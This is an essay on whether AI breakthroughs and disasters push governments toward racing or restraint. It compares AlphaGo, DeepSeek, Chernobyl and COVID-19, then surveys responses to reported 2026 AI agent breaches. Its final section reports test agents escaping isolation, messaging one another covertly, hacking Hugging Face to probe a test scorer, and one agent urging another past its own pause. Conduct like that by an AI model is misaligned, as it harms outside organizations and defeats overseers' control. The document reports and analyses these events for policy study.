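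Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, doubt that China's AI plan was a crash programme. They say it is "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has one clear goal and this plan reads like a wish list that barely explains how to achieve its items except by spending. They trace it to a science ministry that was losing influence and tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. They still warn against dismissing the plan, since Chinese officials put real political capital into such documents and considerable resources usually follow. In their view, it was aimed mainly at China's own problems, such as the cost of health care, and military uses were one goal among several.

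Private investors moved quickly, and China received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI by the end of 2017 (Newsweek, 2019). They may have been responding to AlphaGo, to the plan, or to Chinese internet companies that were already growing and had plenty of data. The plan left commercial AI to companies. The government did not nationalize them, but it did ask them to share resources with the military, a mild form of the soft nationalization that some people expect after an AI shock.

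AlphaGo therefore seems to have convinced some Chinese officials, particularly in the military, that AI mattered more than they had thought. It probably gave the science ministry a better argument for a programme it already wanted. Without the matches, China would very likely still have had a national AI plan by about 2018, though perhaps a less ambitious one.

### DeepSeek and the American stock market

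In the United States, the phrase "Sputnik moment" was in use before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. In *The real DeepSeek revelation*, Albergotti (2025) recalls that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, applied it to DeepSeek's success more than two weeks before the market fell on 27 January, so he must have meant the company's earlier work. Specialists had been following DeepSeek with admiration for most of a year.

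The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the phrase famous by calling R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). He invested in AI companies and, according to The Daily Beast, advised President Trump. Both he and OpenAI stood to gain if Washington treated American AI companies as champions in a contest with China.

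Investors at first worried more about chip sales than about a race. DeepSeek said it had trained its models cheaply, and it had done so despite American limits on selling advanced chips to China. If good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia, which makes most of them, might sell fewer. Its shares fell 17% in a day, erasing $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in Wall Street's history, according to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US*. They rose by almost 9% the next day but were still about a tenth below their price before the fall.

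Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, thought the surprise was misplaced. He wrote that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". The cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling every year, so a company that matched last year's models should have been able to do so for less. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that a competitor would naturally play down the threat. Even so, Amodei's argument resembles the one Eisenhower's advisers made about Sputnik, that people who had followed the trend had little to learn from it.

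### American spending and export controls

The largest American commitments came too early for R1 to have caused them. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Trump announced Stargate at the White House. OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle planned to put up to $500 billion of mostly private money into AI data centres over four years, a project that would have taken more than a day to arrange. Meta had also said, before the market fell, that it would spend as much as $65 billion in 2025. MoneyWeek saw no sign afterwards that the big companies were cutting back.

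A year later the technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called the DeepSeek episode a "Sputnik Moment" that had "sputtered", and described it as partly a wake-up call. DeepSeek may have made executives more reluctant to slow down, but they had announced their building plans before it caused alarm, and demand for computing power gave them another reason to keep building.

Trump treated R1 as a motivator for American companies. On 23 January, three days after R1's release and four days before the market fell, he had already signed an order calling for a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. Race language was common in Washington by then, so there is little evidence that R1 changed how important senior officials thought AI was. It probably did change their estimate of how far ahead the United States was.

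Export controls are a better place to look for an effect, because R1 bore directly on them, but people could cite it to support opposite policies. Critics could say the controls had failed, since DeepSeek had built a strong model anyway and had learned to use its chips more efficiently. Amodei argued that the controls had become more important, because China was now a serious competitor and still short of chips.

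American policy on chip exports went back and forth. The Biden administration issued a broad rule limiting chip exports to most of the world on 13 January, a week before R1 came out. In April the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. In May it cancelled Biden's rule, in July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip. A government sure that it was in a race for a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rival buy better chips, unless it thought, as some officials argued, that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American hardware was a way of winning.

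The measures most clearly due to DeepSeek were small. Texas and several other states, along with some federal agencies, banned its app from official devices within weeks, mainly because they feared user data would reach the Chinese government.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was a critical technology. AlphaGo had roughly the same effect on Chinese officials, since a foreign company had built the best program and its success at Go made AI look important. R1 fits the comparison badly because Americans already thought AI was critical, and R1 showed only that their lead was shorter than they had supposed.

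Calling R1 a Sputnik moment therefore went beyond the evidence. It implied that listeners were behind and should spend more to catch up, as Americans famously did after Sputnik. Describing the same model as a cheap copy of last year's technology would not have suggested a national programme.

Such talk can affect a government that was not its intended audience. In the two-developer game described earlier, each side does better by hurrying if it expects the other to hurry. American commentators who announce that China has had its Sputnik moment are telling Washington that China is racing, and officials in Beijing can also read their calls for a surge of money in response. Published documents show part of this feedback loop. China's 2017 plan cited other countries' AI strategies as a justification, and the American article then cited China's ambitions in asking for more American funding.

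It is much harder to show that talk of a "Sputnik moment" changed spending. The White House published its main AI strategy documents in October 2016, a month after China's expert committee met, so the documents may have strengthened the case for the Chinese plan but did not start it. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, and finds that the languages of international capital and the developmental state had converged in China. This would explain how the phrase spread so easily between investors and officials. It also makes the phrase's effect hard to isolate, because both groups already wanted growth in AI and would have found other words for it.

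### The five questions

Officials saw the AlphaGo and DeepSeek results almost at once, and nobody doubted that AI had produced them. Observers could also check them. DeepSeek let anyone download and run R1, so independent engineers were testing it within days, which may be one reason the alarm over it faded quickly. After Sputnik, American analysts needed four years to discover how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Outsiders probably could not test the AI behind a failed pivotal act, because its owners would have kept it secret and the police might be holding it as evidence.

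AlphaGo raised Chinese officials' estimates of AI's power. R1 mostly raised American estimates of China's AI capabilities, and for a few days it lowered investors' estimates of how many chips AI would need. Both events gave governments reasons to develop AI further. China's plan included laws, ethical rules and safety assessment, but as conditions for developing AI successfully rather than reasons to hold it back. AlphaGo gave China's plan some momentum, while American spending and chip policy would probably have looked much the same without R1.

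AlphaGo and DeepSeek are weak tests of whether a failed AI power grab would start a race between states, even though the technology is the same. DeepMind organized public matches and DeepSeek published a product, so no government had to ask whether it was the next target or whether to arrest the developers. Iran reacted more strongly to Stuxnet than governments that had only watched, and neither Beijing in 2016 nor Washington in 2025 had been attacked. Their mild reactions might therefore understate what governments would do after an AI had been used against them. On the other hand, both systems worked, and a failed operation might impress officials less.

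## Disasters that led to restraint, and one that did not

Hiroshima, Sputnik and AlphaGo mostly made governments want more of the technology they had just seen. People who expect a frightening AI failure to have the opposite effect usually point to accidents. Their best example is Chernobyl, a disaster in one country that led governments on both sides of the Cold War to sign two treaties within five months.

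### Chernobyl and the two conventions

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Radioactive material fell across Europe, as far away as Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people but did not warn other countries, and no treaty required them to. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish officials pressed it.

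On 21 May 1986 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene government experts to draft agreements on notification and assistance in nuclear accidents, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both agreements in Vienna on 26 September, after four months of work, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) called unusually short. The notification agreement took effect on 27 October and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

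The IAEA already existed, which probably explains much of the speed. The Soviet Union was a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference that a Western government had called. The agency also had nuclear experts whom both blocs trusted and staff who knew how to draft treaties. Governments' interests also aligned, because countries that had reactors, or wanted them, needed to reassure the public. According to the IAEA's record, Indonesia's delegate told the September session that the accident had dealt nuclear energy a near-fatal blow and that the industry's future was at stake.

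The treaties were modest. Under the first, a government must report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. Under the second, governments tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each government then decides whether to help and on what terms. Neither treaty limited how many reactors a country could build or how it ran them.

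The agreements that followed Chernobyl did not restrain nuclear weapons either. The notification treaty left out weapons accidents, although the five declared nuclear powers promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*, the great powers opposed extending the duty to radiation from weapons tests in the atmosphere. Chernobyl is therefore strong evidence that a disaster can make rivals cooperate quickly, but only weak evidence that it can make them give up anything they consider important to their power.

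### Three Mile Island

Seven years before Chernobyl, on 28 March 1979, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes turned a cooling fault into a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days earlier.

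After a commission appointed by President Carter reported on the Three Mile Island accident, the federal regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. The industry founded its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance, which put managers under pressure from their peers. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012.

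*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online essay, uses this history to argue that a major AI disaster would all but stop AI research. Activists had said for years that reactors were unsafe, and nuclear scientists had told them that a meltdown was impossible. After a meltdown happened, regulation made new plants uneconomic, even though the accident had not conclusively killed anyone. The essay's main point is that people treat a pandemic as a natural misfortune but can blame a reactor accident on the plant's owner and the industry. If the public could blame Google or Facebook for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to punish those companies.

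The argument about blame is persuasive, but Three Mile Island probably did less to stop American reactors than the essay claims. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before 1979 because construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. The accident made a struggling industry's position much worse. AI companies in 2026 have far more money and customers than the reactor industry had then.

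One commenter on the essay objected that the strongest public pressure had been against military uses of nuclear power, yet these seemed to have escaped real regulation. The commenter suggested that the AI equivalent would be a ban on ordinary people buying GPUs while many laboratories kept working towards AGI. The essay itself forecasts something similar, a reaction like the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a new security bureaucracy, a war in the wrong country, and bigger budgets and wider powers for the intelligence agencies. Such a reaction would restrain companies but do little to restrain the state.

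Three Mile Island produced no treaty. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the accident sharpened an existing argument over nuclear power in Sweden. But no radiation harmed another country, and Americans could correct the failures that the accident exposed themselves. The international measures that followed were voluntary and came slowly. From 1982 the IAEA offered safety reviews to governments that asked for them, and after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators copied the American industry's system of mutual inspection.

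### Five conditions for an international agreement

One analysis for people who work on AI policy compares these accidents with the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. It finds that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions already hold: a competent institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a solution is ready. The cases compare roughly as follows.

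| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Interests agreed | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Little reason to cooperate | At home only | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 |

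The ozone case comes closest to real restraint, because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Scientists had identified the danger in 1974, but the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time the Antarctic hole appeared, a UN agency had done preparatory work for a treaty. DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had also developed profitable substitutes, so the companies could support a ban without losing much.

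Governments took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, which has no means of enforcement and which the United States has not joined. A disaster's severity also seems to matter less than one might expect. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a non-binding plan of action, perhaps because the notification and assistance treaties already existed.

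There are too few cases to tell which of the five conditions are necessary, so the analysis treats them as a rough guide and doesn't use them to predict outcomes. It argues that AI would start at a disadvantage because no existing body has both the expertise and the diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986, and because the cause of an AI disaster might be much harder to establish than the source of a radioactive cloud.

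### Soares's argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made the pessimistic case in 2022. He had been telling members of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, to help them anticipate how viruses will evolve and design vaccines. Critics think an accident could start a pandemic, and nobody has settled whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.

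Soares thought a ban should have been easy because few researchers do this work, governments often fund it, and no large industry depends on it. The pandemic had also killed millions of people. Yet he saw no sign of a worldwide ban, and the American government was still funding such experiments. He argued that if governments could not manage this ban, they would not restrain AI, where there is far more money in carrying on and the danger is harder to explain.

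Several people answered that he was generalizing from one failure. Governments can handle one problem badly and a harder one well. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, although many states had strong reasons to want them, and governments have destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under inspection. Others cited the Y2K computer repairs, the securing of Soviet nuclear materials after the Cold War, and asteroid tracking.

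The arms control examples are less encouraging than they first appear. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons and had enough influence over their allies to do so, but both kept their own. Chemical weapons had failed to break the deadlock of the First World War and were of little use against a well-equipped army. One participant recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into such cases and concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. If Sandberg is right, AI would be among the hardest technologies to ban. Another participant quoted Yudkowsky as saying that uranium is not found in every country and that nuclear bombs don't make their owners rich.

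A defender of Soares replied that his standard was higher than his critics supposed. Soares thinks controlling AGI is much harder than anything governments have achieved, so a response as good as their best past efforts would still fall short. His conclusion therefore depends less on COVID-19 than on how hard he thinks AI alignment is. Readers who think alignment is easier can accept what he says about the pandemic and still expect a useful government response.

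### Gain-of-function policy since 2022

One reader asked Soares's side whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change their view. The restriction took almost four years to arrive. The United States had restricted such work before the pandemic. According to Reason (2025), the Obama administration paused some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a framework for reviewing them followed in 2017. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote stricter rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

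They never did. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began terminating or suspending projects that summer. The White House missed the 120-day deadline by more than ten months.

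The United States Government (2026) finally issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July. It bars federal funding for experiments that are intended to cause, do cause or carry a substantial risk of causing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it to evade vaccines, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that might produce such an outcome needs approval from an independent review body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

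The ban covers only research that the government pays for, and according to a footnote, stopping the rest would need a new law. Institutions that take federal money must report risky work that others fund, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. It also allows a faster review of projects critical to national security if officials judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. Agencies have until mid-November to issue guidance.

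Not all scientists see these restrictions as sensible and overdue. The American Society for Microbiology objected that their broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

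Soares's claim that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" is therefore now a poor description of American policy, though it has held up better as a forecast of the world's response. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in *Will there be warning shots?* that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for the work, but said it continued largely unfettered worldwide. They suspected that political quarrels over the pandemic had made the problem harder to solve. The quarrels may also have helped to produce the American ban, since Trump has long blamed a Chinese laboratory for COVID-19, and officials could act on that belief without scientific agreement. Still, the easy test case took six years from the start of the pandemic to produce a funding rule in one country.

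### What makes a warning shot work

In 2026, supporters of MIRI's proposed halt to AI development published a framework that sets out eight conditions. They count an event as a success only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

- Likely: the event has to be plausible, given what people know about AI.
- Timely: it has to happen while there is still time to prevent the catastrophe.
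- Visceral: people have to feel its effects. A 2021 attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, caused queues at petrol stations and drew in the White House. Hackers who cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 did something more sophisticated, but few people outside the security world remember it.
- Sudden: the harm has to arrive in a short period. If it builds up gradually, people get used to it.
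- Unexpected: it has to surprise the people whose minds need changing. An event that fits their existing expectations gives them no reason to think again.
- Attributed: they have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: the event has to make them hostile to further AI development.
- Response available: somebody has to have a workable policy ready, with people in a position to push for it.

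Most of these conditions concern whether people notice the event and what they blame for it, and Chernobyl easily meets them. The backlash condition is the most relevant to a failed pivotal act, because an event can meet all the others and still lead governments to build more AI.

The framework has been tested on several imagined disasters, which often fail to produce a backlash against AI. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and the medical response would probably rely on AI too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to use such an attack as an argument for hurrying. They imagine the companies claiming that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and asking for freedom to build something better at defending against pandemics. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have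 seen through the trick. A cyberattack on power or water supplies could likewise lead governments to seek AI defences, though the argument for those defences might fail if the attacks continued and the defences plainly did not work.

Military success is even less likely to cause a backlash. The American armed forces use a system called Maven to combine data from many sensors and select targets. According to the framework, about 80,000 people now use it, and language models have made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Officers who see those results have little reason to want less AI, and if an enemy caught up, they would want to pull ahead again. Ukraine's general staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties by as much as 30 per cent, and civilians who see machines destroyed instead of soldiers may want their own army to buy some.

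The paper suggests that a dramatic demonstration, such as one AI-programmed drone beating ten ordinary ones, might alarm governments that lagged behind. But Sputnik alarmed American voters in the same way, and they asked for more rockets. A government that had just watched a rival's drones win would probably prefer better drones to a treaty, unless it thought it could not catch up.

### Danger with and without new power

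Chernobyl revealed a danger but no new capability. Governments already knew how much electricity a reactor could produce, and defence ministries learned no new way to defeat an enemy. A government could adopt stricter safety rules without giving its rivals an advantage. It also had good reason to want them to adopt the rules, because fallout from their reactors could land on its territory.

A failed pivotal act that burned chip factories would show states that AI is dangerous, which is a reason for restraint. It would also show them that AI could reach defended sites abroad, a capability most defence ministries would like to have.

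The two-developer game described earlier can illustrate the difference. A developer whose rival holds back gains by hurrying if the prize exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. At a 20% chance the threshold is 0.25, so hurrying is worthwhile for a prize of 0.5. An accident that raises the estimated chance to 40% lifts the threshold to about 0.67, and mutual restraint becomes stable. If the same event also persuades governments that the prize is worth 0.8, hurrying becomes worthwhile again, even though the estimated danger has doubled. These figures are illustrative.

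How frightening the event looked would depend partly on whether officials thought the AI had obeyed its owners. An AI that had attacked on its own initiative would resemble a reactor out of control, and few governments would want such a system. But officials could still decide that the owners had been careless and that their own government would control it better. After Chernobyl, Western governments could tell voters that their own reactors had a safer design, and blaming a reckless company would be at least as easy.

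Chernobyl also suggests a middle course, in which governments agree to warn one another when an AI system escapes control and to help contain it, but leave their own military programmes out of the agreement. They would share an interest in this, as the nuclear powers did in 1986. Such a treaty could make accidents less deadly without slowing a race between states.

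## Government responses to the AI agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that work through long tasks, choosing each step themselves. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to stop rival AI projects or gain power over anyone, and no person ordered the attack. Other companies and testers reported similar cases around the same time, and none of those was an attempt at a pivotal act either.

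The breach is more like a reactor running out of control than like Hiroshima or Stuxnet. It is useful here because, unlike in any earlier case, an AI system carried out the attack, and because much of the government response over the next four months is on the public record.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some tasks may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

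Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the research organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

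In July, Fortune (2026) described agents searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to the test. But METR's team concluded that the agents could already produce the right answers by cheating. METR's team thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' results.

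Some agents recognized that they were going beyond their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but reminded itself that the goal was to find a solution. Another reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A third agent then posted a message saying to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, which is the closest thing to an order reported so far.

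METR's account has limits. Its researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied on AI tools they call often unreliable to read them. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details. METR also says it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI was slow to notice the breaches. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own network, where a security alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission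 in late May, and staff decided in June that they did not need to stop a test.

Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had breached other organizations during security tests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice used real outside accounts and services without permission. The Decoder noted that METR had already recorded dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

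### The record from May to November

The table sorts the main responses into restraint, cooperation, racing and state control. Some began before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Begun before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–19 May | US and Chinese leaders agree to hold government talks on AI | Cooperation | Yes |
| 12 June | US government suspends two Anthropic models | State control | Yes |
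| 31 July–9 September | Members of Congress demand briefings, logs and testimony | Restraint | No |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general ask OpenAI to stop the tests | Restraint | A wider state inquiry had |
| August–September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Restraint by companies | No |
| 25 September | US and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Cooperation | The dialogue had |
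| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary restraint | No |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Restraint | Reportedly |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a Super Intelligence Force | State control | No |
| 5 November | Justice Department sets up its own task force | State control | No |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree that humans must stay in military decisions | Cooperation | In part |
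| November | US says it will restrict sales of advanced chips to China | Racing | Yes |

### Demands for restraint

The first letters focused on OpenAI's carelessness. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, wrote to the company to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that OpenAI seemed not to have noticed in time. The same day, in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dozens of campaign groups and academics called the breach a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation and binding federal standards.

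Attorneys general from fifteen states, led by Iowa's, went further on 3 August, telling OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they also told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. This was one of the few official demands that OpenAI scale back any of its activities. Three weeks later Alabama issued a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, has legal force.

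Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) shows that a group of states was already asking OpenAI about a wide range of subjects in June. The breach gave them a specific complaint, which is easier to pursue than general unease about AI.

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI to release the logs of the incident, and 22 members wrote to Anthropic about its three cases. House Democrats also pressed Speaker Mike Johnson to have both chief executives testify under oath. Common Dreams quotes them calling the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" for worse to come. Both companies replied, but on 2 September Rep. Casar's office (2026) announced that neither had given enough information and that OpenAI had not released the logs.

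Senator Richard Blumenthal's office then published a letter (2026) that he wrote on 9 September to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He cited new evidence that the agents had taken over public websites to coordinate their work, and reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. He also thought changes to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had made it harder to audit. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach the same month, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

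The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on 30 September. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so it was probably not a response to the breach.

By late November these efforts had raised many questions but created few new obligations. Most of the lawmakers who signed the letters were Democrats, who controlled neither chamber. The party won both in the elections of 3 November and will take control in January 2027, with at least 252 of the 435 House seats according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. By then Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, was calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She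 was responding most immediately to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of losing control of such systems.

### The companies' pauses

After July, the companies put more limits on their own work than any government imposed on them. OpenAI locked away the research model behind the attack, tightened its test environments and delayed its largest training runs, keeping the largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, on models OpenAI planned to release. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

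OpenAI paused training again in September. An agent in training had got past its internet restrictions on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to the company's disclosure that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI promised not to resume until it trusted its extra safeguards.

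The Hugging Face breach only partly explains these measures. OpenAI gave the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for tightening its safeguards. The August pause was also short, and the company released Astra in early September. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, so none had any assurance that its rivals would wait.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

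The Trump administration had already shown it was willing to intervene when it suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. In August, a group of senators complained in a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that the government's process for such decisions was a "black-box". The suspension was a clearer use of state power over an AI company than anything the government did in response to the agents.

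The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was much gentler. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. It addresses the complaint that OpenAI had failed to supervise its own tests, but it leaves supervision to the companies and auditors.

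On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Its tasks include drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*).

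Trump chose an intelligence chief for the job rather than a science adviser or a commerce official, which suggests that he sees AI largely as a security problem. But the Force's announced work is planning and consultation, whereas the committee Stalin created two weeks after Hiroshima could draw on the state budget and take over factories.

The Justice Department created its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters who might compromise or misuse American AI. No such actor was involved in July, when the agents belonged to an American company, and the task force would have had little to do about them. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, stressed that American innovators would continue to drive the technology's development.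 None of these measures amounts to the nationalization that some Americans have been calling for.

### The talks with China

The US and China agreed in May to hold talks on AI, but their dialogue is the response most easily misread as an effect of the breach. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirming the agreement on 19 May, shortly after Trump's trip to Beijing. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning the September meeting. Several sources had described the plan to Reuters, so it must have existed before that day. When the White House announced the dialogue on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater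 Cooperation On AI* (2026) linked it to weeks of growing calls for AI regulation.

The subject of the talks changed between May and September. In May, Bessent described a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The September announcement added a channel, not mentioned in the May accounts, through which the two governments could tell each other about AI incidents. The likeliest explanation is that officials had learned from the summer's breaches about a kind of accident they had not been planning for, although they may also have wanted a hotline for years and found a good moment to announce it.

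Bessent told an American audience in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Governments made a similar agreement after Chernobyl, promising to report nuclear accidents without giving up their reactors. The American and Chinese governments have published less detail, however, and neither has bound itself by treaty. The White House announced the channel as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

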